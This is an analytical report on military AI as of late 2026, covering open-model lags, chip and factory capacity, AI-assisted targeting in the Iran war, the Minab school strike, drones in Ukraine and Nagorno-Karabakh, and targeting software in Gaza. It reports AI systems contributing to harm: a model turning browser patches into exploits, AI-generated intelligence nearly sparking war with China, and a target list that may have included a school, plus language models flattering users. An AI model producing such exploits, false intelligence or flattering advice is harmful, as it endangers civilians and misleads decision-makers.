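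Iraq shows how an attack can backfire. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which French companies were still building. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's work towards a bomb had lacked direction until then, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined programme. By one estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Coalition bombers missed much of the programme during the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors dismantled it afterwards.

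Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The effect of the 2025 strikes on Iran is disputed. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. These cases are too few to give a reliable success rate for such strikes. An AI model with copies elsewhere would also be harder to destroy than a reactor.

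### The lead in AI models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. It combined results from many tests into one score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it then measured how long it had been since the leading closed model did not score clearly higher than that day's best open model.

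This rule is lenient toward open models. If they had to score strictly higher than an older closed model to count as having caught up, the lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

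The real lag between open and closed models may be longer still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. It adds that some private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models can run them badly.

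Government testers have also measured the lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results, including those from a test of how well models understand photos of furniture assembly.

| What was tested | Tester | Lag behind the best closed models |
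|---|---|---|
| General ability, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | about 8 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | about 7 months |

Even an older model can be useful in war. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a militia could afford.

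Most of the leading open models are Chinese, partly because the United States restricted sales of its best chips. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Chinese companies then turned to open models built on "good enough" technology.

### Chips, factories and trained forces

A weaker side can download an AI model in an afternoon, but building a chip factory takes far longer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Five American companies owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American lead is growing, but it is vulnerable because a single Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American AI data centres, according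 to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

China has the advantage in factories. According to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed 32,200. China also makes at least 90% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors. The page draws on a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, which argues that being able to build autonomous systems faster, more cheaply and in greater numbers than the enemy helps decide an unmanned war. Robot installations are only a rough guide to that ability, since many industrial robots make cars. Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that China still relied on foreign suppliers for high-performance AI chips and some robot parts, such as torque sensors.

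Combat experience takes longer to acquire than chips or robots, and China last fought a major war in 1979. The United States and China each lack something the other has, but a small state may lack all three. Even if its AI models were only four months behind, it could be decades behind in the ability to build and command an AI army.

### Whether a small lead could grow

Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry that a small lead could grow quickly if AI takes over AI research. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its systems become good enough to make research ten times faster. In the next four months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old speed. The follower then reaches the same point and speeds up by the same amount. The leader's systems are now much further ahead, but the follower still needs only four months to reach the leader's current level.

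The lag in time grows if the follower's research speeds up less than the leader's, perhaps because the follower has fewer chips. If its research becomes only five times faster, the follower needs eight months to cover those 40 months of progress. By the end of the leader's first year of faster research, the follower is 16 months behind. The gap in computing power may therefore matter more than the present gap in models.

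Copying tends to shorten a lead, because a follower that can steal each new model, or train its own on the model's answers, doesn't have to repeat all the research. The leader could prevent some of this by keeping its best models secret, but it would then lose the income from selling them. Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country would get far enough ahead in general AI to lock in its advantage before others caught up, though his article was mainly about narrower systems.

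Measurements so far don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Neither comparison would reveal a company whose unreleased model was far ahead.

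## The 2026 war on Iran: AI-assisted targeting against a weaker state

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, starting the largest war so far between a side with extensive military AI and a side with far less. In the first 24 hours, they hit more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Nine months later, his son led the country, and Iran was still attacking ships and American bases.

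AI mainly helped the attackers' human staff choose targets for pilots and missile crews; the attackers did not have an AI army. Defense One (2026) lists the jets that the United States used on the first day, from F-35 stealth fighters to the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft from the 1970s, and all of them had pilots. American bombers flew 62 missions in the first six weeks, some longer than 30 hours, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site. The United States also fired cheap one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, but they were a small part of the force.

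### From sensor data to a strike

The staff used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the software takes a user from raw data to an ordered strike.

Maven first combines data from many sources on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, such as drone video, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it.

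Image-recognition models then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. In tests before the war, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

Anthropic's language model Claude, which Palantir added to Maven in late 2024, helps with the next step, ranking targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can ask the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries in order of strategic importance.

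A human then selects a target. Maven suggests aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks an option and orders the attack from the same screen, a job that once took eight or nine separate systems. Officers were supposed to review every target before giving the order.

After the strike, drones and satellites observe the damage. According to Klare, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, and the process starts again.

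Accounts differ on how much of this work Claude did. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that CENTCOM used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, says the Pentagon was reportedly also using AI to judge whether attacks were legal. But a source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* (International Business Times UK) reports that the Pentagon has also credited Grok, a rival model from Musk's xAI, with helping to deliver 2,000 strikes in 96 hours.

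The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war for its article *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, so nobody outside the government can say how many targets a language model proposed or how many of those officers rejected.

The Pentagon was looking for a replacement for Claude during the war because of its dispute with Anthropic. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, but Emil Michael said he couldn't just turn on other models, because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

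### How many targets

O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis published on 26 November, that the number of targets had reached 13,000 within the war's first month. In official figures, the count reached that level about a week later. The table combines figures from the 12 March, 28 March and 6 April editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) with CENTCOM totals reported by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, and by Mobility Engineering in *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*.

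| Date | Targets struck so far | New targets per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 March | over 5,000 | about 440 |
| 12 March | about 6,000 | about 330 |
| 24 March | over 9,000 | about 250 |
| 28 March | over 11,000 | about 500 |
| 1 April | over 12,300 | about 330 |
| 6 April | over 13,000 | about 140 |

The daily rates are rough because CENTCOM rounded its totals. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's figure.

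The 13,000 figure counts targets, though some reports give it as the number of strikes. One target may take several bombs, and a large base may contain many targets. The totals cover only American forces and exclude Israel's strikes. The White House said the 13,000 included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, which together make up less than 40% of the total.

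The first day's figure is weak evidence of how fast the software works in battle, because planners could prepare that list before the war. The number of targets that appeared during the fighting is a better measure. General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, said there were more than 4,000 of these, or just over 100 a day.

Kane and Chaudhry also cite the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which claims that the programme had sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. If so, the software could find targets almost 15 times as fast as American forces hit them on an average day, and aircraft and weapons would have limited the campaign much more than analysis did.

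### Claims about speed and staff

Many articles about the war say that AI let 20 people do the work of 2,000. Tech Brew, for example, writes that identifying targets took 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and that AI "apparently" cut this to about 20 in Iran.

The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), published 18 months before the war. The report studied Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven. Probasco wrote that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 war that had more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed participants and watched one exercise, but the report doesn't explain how anyone measured performance. Units in the exercises fired at practice targets, which don't hide or shoot back. She also gave 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as the army's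 goal, not as a measured speed.

No public source gives the number of people who checked the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. If 20 people had checked them all, working for 24 hours without a break, they could have spent about 29 minutes of one person's time on each target.

CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Project Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion. These claims are hard to reconcile. The first implies that American forces could hit only about 100 targets a day before Maven, but the second implies that they hit several hundred a day in 2003, 14 years before the project began. The tenfold figure may describe how fast analysts find targets. Manson quotes an anonymous intelligence official who said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and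 that language models had made it another five times faster.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes two commanders who say AI sped up their work. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said it had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who runs Air Force special operations, said threat warnings now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Conley's claim is more useful because it describes a single task that someone could time. Both men lead forces that want more of the technology, and neither has published data.

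The Pentagon reported that Maven's peak daily traffic rose by 4,425%, to about 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). This shows that staff relied heavily on the software, but not that they chose better targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. Other counts range from 168 to at least 175.

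The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects Iran's regime. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show the building inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). American intelligence maps apparently still showed the school as part of the base a decade later.

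It isn't clear whether AI contributed to the mistake. According to Klare, CENTCOM's preliminary assessment found that the building had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But American officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". O'Connor cites later reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

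These accounts may all be partly true. If a person marked the building as military years ago and Maven copied the label, the original mistake was human, and the software passed it on to people who trusted the list. The public still doesn't know who or what proposed the target, whether anyone looked at a recent picture, or who ignored the warnings.

The strike came on the first day, so planners may have had weeks to check the target. If they did, the rush of battle is a poor excuse. Software could have helped by comparing old and new satellite images, which image recognition does well. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in their AI tools and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that only copies existing procedures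 can produce the same errors faster.

American forces made errors of this kind before they had AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a warplane and killed all 290 people on board. But an army that strikes faster can make more mistakes in a day. If 1% of targets are wrong, a force that hits 100 a day makes one error, and a force that hits 1,000 makes ten.

### The war in December 2026

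The heavy bombing lasted 38 days. In June, the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but talks on a final deal stalled, and fighting resumed in July. According to O'Connor, Cooper told Washington that month that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran. The two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes in early December, when American aircraft attacked missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil left the Persian Gulf through the strait.

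Both governments say they are winning. Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region, and CENTCOM counted more than 155 damaged or destroyed Iranian vessels. In June, Turse (2026) argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump said he no longer needed a deal.

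Iran has made the strait dangerous but hasn't fully closed it. O'Connor describes only a few tankers making the passage, and some tracking data support this. International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that visible traffic in late November was about 6% of normal. But visible traffic is a poor measure, because many ships now cross at night with their tracking signals off. British naval figures, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika took from the Financial Times, show 263 ships in the week to 18 November. That is about 38 a day, down 72% from about 135 a day before the war.

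Oil exports have recovered much more than shipping. In *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*, Ghaddar and Adomaitis of Reuters report that the Arab Gulf states' crude exports were at 88% of their pre-war level. About two-thirds of the region's crude leaves by tanker through the strait under American protection, and the rest is piped to ports outside it, according to Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount*.

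### How Iran held out

Iran is largely mountainous and almost four times the size of Iraq, and it had prepared for this kind of war for decades. It kept missiles in tunnels and on trucks, and the IRGC had equipped its provincial commands to fight on if they lost contact with Tehran. Killing Khamenei therefore didn't have the effect that capturing Atahualpa had in Peru. Caine's 4,000 targets that appeared during the fighting suggest that many Iranian weapons stayed hidden or kept moving until shortly before the Americans hit them. Even if the target list was empty, Iran could still have weapons that American sensors were unable to find.

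Iran also had weapons cheap enough to keep firing. Its Shahed attack drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, while one missile for the American Patriot air-defence system costs about $4 million, the price of 80 to 200 drones. Cooper said Iran attacked 12 countries in the first two weeks, which forced the United States and its partners to spread out their defences. The low-cost drones the United States used in the war are close copies of the Shahed.

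At sea, geography helped Iran even more. The strait is just over 20 miles wide at its narrowest point, and Iran holds its northern shore. Tankers have to pass within range of Iranian missiles, drones, mines and small boats, so Iran doesn't need satellites or advanced AI to find them. CENTCOM says its forces have protected more than 4,000 crossings, but Iran needs to hit only a few ships to frighten the owners of the rest. Noam Raydan of the Washington Institute, who tracks the attacks, counted at least 33 ships hit in November. British naval monitors reported 17 attacks that month, partly because the two counts use different rules. At least 26 seafarers have died since the war began.

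These attacks have made the war more damaging to continue, both economically and politically. The cost of shipping oil to Asia rose more than fivefold, to as much as $37 a barrel, and in early December oil was still roughly 30% more expensive than before the war. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in November's midterm elections. Iran has also tried to increase the losses from each hit by attacking the tugboats that rescue damaged tankers. Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group thinks that hitting single tankers lets Iran add pressure without risking the much wider war that an attack on the Gulf's oil plants might start.

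The United States is applying economic pressure too, and Iran may be less able to bear it. An American naval blockade had turned back 163 ships by early December. Iran has sold all 136 million barrels of oil that it had stored outside the region when the war began. Payments from China arrive late, so Iran's oil revenue could fall to zero in mid-December, though some smuggled cargoes still get through. The rial has fallen to a record low of more than three million to the dollar.

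Azizi warns that Iran may risk escalation now rather than wait until its position gets worse. The declining side in the two-period example reasons the same way, although Iran's decline comes mainly from warships and lost oil sales rather than from a future gain in American AI.

### Did AI fail?

Some people think the war showed that AI falls short of its promise. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes a version of this case in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations, not strategy*. He relays a diplomat's view that the United States underestimated Iran's resilience and failed to foresee its countermoves. He argues that language models are bad at strategy because they lack a deep understanding of the world, handle new situations poorly and flatter their users. But he only presumes that American leaders used AI to plan their strategy, and there is no public evidence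 that AI persuaded them to start the war.

AI made serious errors. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) traces the false report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship to a human analyst who relied on an AI model's claims. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon for requiring its forces to adopt new models within 30 days of release without building up the staff and facilities to test them. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war also exposed a need for better planning over the next 90 days. These faults matter, but they don't explain why Iran kept fighting. No public evidence suggests that the Americans ran short of targets in the first weeks, and it is hard to see how a more accurate list would have reopened the strait.

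The more convincing explanation is that the AI worked but air power could not achieve the political aim. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. At half the speed, the Americans would have hit the same 13,000 targets in 76 days instead of 38. Greater speed helps if it stops the enemy from making repairs, which American officials say it did, but it can't make a government surrender once the attacker has run out of useful targets.

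Air campaigns had this problem long before AI. American bombers ran short of targets in North Korea in the early 1950s, and the war went on. In 1999, NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days and got Serbian forces out of Kosovo, but Slobodan Milošević stayed in power for another year. Bombing has sometimes won limited concessions, but it has rarely brought down a government without the help of an army or a strong opposition on the ground.

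AI may still have contributed to the political failure by making a quick victory look likely. A month before the war, Hegseth promised an "AI-first" military, and the first day's results seemed to prove him right. Whether such expectations influenced the decision to attack is unknown.

### Why the war can't isolate the effect of AI

Even without AI, the United States and Israel would have been far stronger than Iran. They had stealth aircraft, refuelling tankers, satellites and precision weapons, and had already damaged Iran's air defences in June 2025. An American-led coalition beat Iraq even more decisively in 1991 with paper maps and far less computing power. Israel also used its own AI systems, so American data alone can't account for the joint campaign.

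Iran's survival is just as hard to attribute. It reflects the country's size and preparation, and the limits the attackers set for themselves. The United States did not try to occupy Iran, and in late 2026 it was holding Israel back from new strikes. A larger American effort might have had a different result with the same software.

The war is therefore good evidence that a large state can survive months of AI-assisted bombing, but weak evidence about what a true AI army could do. Such an army might have been able to guard every tanker with thousands of autonomous boats and hold the Iranian shore with robots, but neither force existed in 2026.

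No published study compares the campaign with and without Maven in the way Biddle's simulation did for conditions at 73 Easting. Such a study would need data that the Pentagon hasn't released, such as how long each target took to approve, how often officers rejected the software's suggestions, and how many of the 13,000 targets were correctly identified.

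## What drones and autonomy have done in Ukraine, Nagorno-Karabakh and Gaza

When Azerbaijan went to war with Armenia in 2020, it had far more armed drones. In Ukraine, both sides have used millions of drones. In Gaza, a state with AI targeting software fought an armed group that had nothing comparable. All three wars involved heavy ground fighting, so they are better evidence than the bombing of Iran of how much drones and AI help an army take and hold territory.

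Most of the drones in these wars were remote-controlled. A pilot watches the drone's video, steers it and decides when to strike, so an army with a million such drones still needs tens of thousands of pilots. A fully autonomous drone would need no pilot. News reports often use "AI drones" for both kinds and for piloted drones whose software handles one part of the flight.

### Azerbaijan's 44-day war

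Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that other states recognise as part of Azerbaijan, but Armenian forces had held it since the 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and won in 44 days. By official counts, about 3,800 Armenian and 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died. The ceasefire gave Azerbaijan the surrounding districts and part of the region. Azerbaijan took the rest in a one-day attack in 2023.

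*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that Azerbaijan fought in Nagorno-Karabakh with Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which carry small guided bombs, and more than 200 Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then crash into a target. Early in the war, its drones destroyed about 60 air-defence systems. Armenia lost about a third of its tanks in the war and shot down only two TB2s.

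Calcara and colleagues dispute many commentators' conclusion that drones won the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. They argue that since the 1960s, radar and guided missiles have made air warfare so deadly that both aircraft and air defences have to avoid being found. In their view, drones are part of this contest and haven't ended it. During the war, Azerbaijan turned old An-2 propeller planes into remote-controlled decoys. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to shoot at the decoys, they revealed the radars' positions, and Azerbaijan destroyed the radars.

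The tactic worked partly because Armenia was bad at hiding its forces and detecting drones. Its troops moved in large groups, in the open and in daylight. Many of its missile systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s and couldn't track small, slow aircraft. Azerbaijani drones did less well once Armenia received modern Russian jammers and missiles, which came too late and in small numbers. Air defences in Libya and Syria had already shot down some of the same types of drone.

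Drones also played little part in the war's most important battle, for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city, which 2,000 Armenian troops were defending. Fog kept the drones out of the fight, and the attackers took the city in close street fighting with rockets and artillery. Armenia gave in soon afterwards.

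Azerbaijan needed infantry to take Shusha, but that doesn't show it could have won without drones, which had spent weeks destroying Armenian guns and vehicles before the battle. Azerbaijan also spent more than three times as much as Armenia on defence in 2020 and had help from Turkish commanders and electronic warfare units. Nobody can say how it would have done with the money and the help but no drones. Calcara and colleagues accept that their evidence isn't definitive, and they studied mainly drones weighing over 600 kilograms.

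A useful example for a side without AI comes from Idlib, Syria, in early 2020. Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, then hit them with drones and artillery. Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrian army switched from mobile phones to paper messages.

### Ukraine's millions of drones

In Ukraine, the typical drone is a small first-person-view (FPV) aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles and crashes into the target. Most cost less than $1,000. Ukraine produced nearly five million drones of all types in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expected it to produce eight or nine million FPV drones alone in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

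Official figures also point to very fast growth, though they cover purchases, not production. The purchasing agency of Ukraine's defence ministry ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Russia is expanding too. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

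Ukraine says its forces killed or severely wounded 46,230 Russian soldiers in September 2026 and that drones caused 32,739 of these casualties, or about 70%. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) explains that units film each hit and earn points they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. The videos make the count easier to check, but the points give units a reason to claim as much as they can. The drone share may also be too high if artillery casualties are harder to film.

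*302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026) gives monthly casualties of between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September, with no steady rise. If Ukraine launches about 9,000 drones a day, there was one casualty for every eight drones in September, but many drones only watch, carry supplies or attack vehicles.

Ukrainian counts can also contradict each other. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that officials said Ukrainian forces had hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, while the General Staff's total since 2022 was only 3,213.

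Drones have changed tactics in Ukraine. They now threaten anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, and a Ukrainian military spokesperson said in September that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Russian assault groups, which once had dozens of soldiers, now often have only a few.

### Jamming, cables and onboard guidance

An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to its pilot, which the enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The drone may also lose the signal just before it hits its target, because hills and buildings block the radio waves as it descends.

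Some drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio with a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. The cable also gives the pilot a clear picture until the end of the flight, but the spool adds weight and the cable can snag or break. Russia was the first to use these drones widely. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that senior Ukrainians at first resisted them as too low-tech. A fibre-optic drone is no more autonomous than a radio-controlled one, because a pilot still flies it.

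The other answer is *terminal guidance*, in which the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes are still not very precise. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300. If a $700 drone has a 15% chance of reaching its target, each arrival costs about $4,700. If the module raises that chance to 75%, each arrival costs about $1,300, including the module.

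Terminal guidance produces a large gain from a small amount of autonomy. The software doesn't choose the target, so a drone that has it isn't an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. Some drones are more autonomous, such as Ukraine's Saker Scout, which can recognise 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack after losing contact. Steckler says every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, despite reports of fully autonomous Russian drones such as the V2U.

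Ukraine's recruitment of drone pilots supports Steckler. The country trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and was still looking for more, which would make little sense if software could do the job. Soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The head of The Fourth Law, who might be expected to promote autonomy, said in January 2026 that the state of drone swarming was "overstated".

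The best object-recognition programs perform about 30% worse on the small computers that fit on a drone than their laboratory versions do. They also have to tell a working tank from a wrecked one, or a real gun from a plywood copy. Larger aircraft can carry better sensors and computers, so Steckler expects the first highly autonomous drones to be big and expensive. A poorer side may therefore get millions of piloted drones long before millions of autonomous ones.

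### Robots on the ground

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs along routes where drones would probably have destroyed a truck. So far, the robots handle at most 0.3% of medical evacuations.

Operators steer nearly all of these robots, but a few can drive themselves. In one mission, a robot drove almost 20 kilometres without an operator, along a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser and modelled in 3D. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) calls this a world first. The robot maker Tencore makes the same claim for a 17-hour operation with its own software, but in November it had said only that its first combat mission was "maybe"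 the world's first (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). Following a route that soldiers have scanned is much easier than crossing unknown ground under fire.

Russian sources say Ukraine sent 28 robots against positions near Lyman in October, some with grenade launchers and others packed with explosives, and that Russian drones stopped the attack. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) notes that Ukraine had not confirmed the attack and that coordinating so many remote-controlled vehicles is difficult.

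Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, whose Third Army Corps reportedly made the attack, wants unmanned systems to replace about a third of his frontline troops by the end of 2026. He says infantry now does only about 10% of the tasks it used to do. But Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, says armies will still need soldiers for many jobs because unmanned systems have limited mobility and production is limited.

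### Whether hiding still works

Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offset-X Evolved* that sensors are now everywhere, so armies can hardly mass their forces or achieve surprise. They expect the side that best combines sensors, AI and autonomy to operate faster than any army that relies on people. The drone maker Eric Schmidt chairs their organisation.

Russian assault tactics support part of this argument. Massing tanks near the front has become extremely dangerous, in large part because of huge numbers of cheap drones. Hiding has also become harder, but both armies still do it with decoys, smoke, fake bunkers and cloaks that mask body heat. Small infantry groups still get through often enough for Russia to keep sending them.

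Calcara and colleagues and Lyons and colleagues are also partly writing about different kinds of drone. Large drones have remained easy targets for modern air defences. Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian pilot who gave an American Gray Eagle drone a 90% chance of being shot down. FPV drones cost so little that their owners can lose seven out of eight and still gain more than they lose. Calcara and colleagues' evidence is strong on large drones but came too early to settle the question about small ones.

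Large numbers of drones have clearly changed ground combat in Ukraine, but they haven't given either side a quick victory. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, attributed this to how fast each side copied the other, which was easier because much of the technology was commercial. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia later added jet-powered drones to its air attacks while Ukraine developed drones to intercept them. A side without comparable drones would probably have done much worse than either.

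### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Israel began its war in Gaza after Hamas killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. The decision-support systems it used included the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to be militants.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, the Israeli military's AI targeting system, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 people as possible targets in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was male. They also said a check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people.

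The Israeli army disputed this account. It said Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources and not a list of people to attack, and that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders can't check either version without the army's records.

Israel said it struck about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. That was about four times the rate in its 2014 war in Gaza. Software may have helped produce so many targets, but Israel also had much broader aims than in 2014 and accepted far more civilian deaths. According to the officers, the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one low-ranking militant, a limit set by people rather than software.

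By the ceasefire of October 2025, the war had killed more than 67,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, which doesn't count fighters and civilians separately. Israel claimed to have killed around 20,000 fighters. Even if that is true, about 70% of the dead were civilians. No public data show how many of them died in strikes that Lavender or the Gospel had suggested.

Hamas lost most of its senior leaders but survived. Reuters reported in January 2025 that American intelligence estimated the group had recruited 10,000 to 15,000 members during the war, roughly as many as it had lost. When the ceasefire began, its gunmen, who had hidden in tunnels and among civilians, quickly returned to the streets. As in Iran, faster targeting didn't solve the political problem, and Israel had not established another government to replace Hamas.

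### What the three wars can show

As in the war on Iran, the effect of AI and drones is hard to separate from an army's other advantages. In Gaza, Israel had complete control of the air as well as AI. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones throughout, so there is no direct comparison with an army that has none.

Changes within a war are better evidence than comparisons between wars, because the armies, the ground and the aims stay roughly the same. For example, Turkey's sudden loss of targets in Idlib is better evidence about hiding than a comparison between Armenia and Ukraine would be. The higher hit rates with onboard guidance are useful for the same reason, although pilots may save the guidance modules for easier or more important missions, which could skew the comparison.

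Three cases can also disprove a sweeping claim. Hamas's survival shows that a state with AI targeting won't always destroy an armed group without it, even in a small territory and with very heavy bombing.

### Drones in the hands of armed groups

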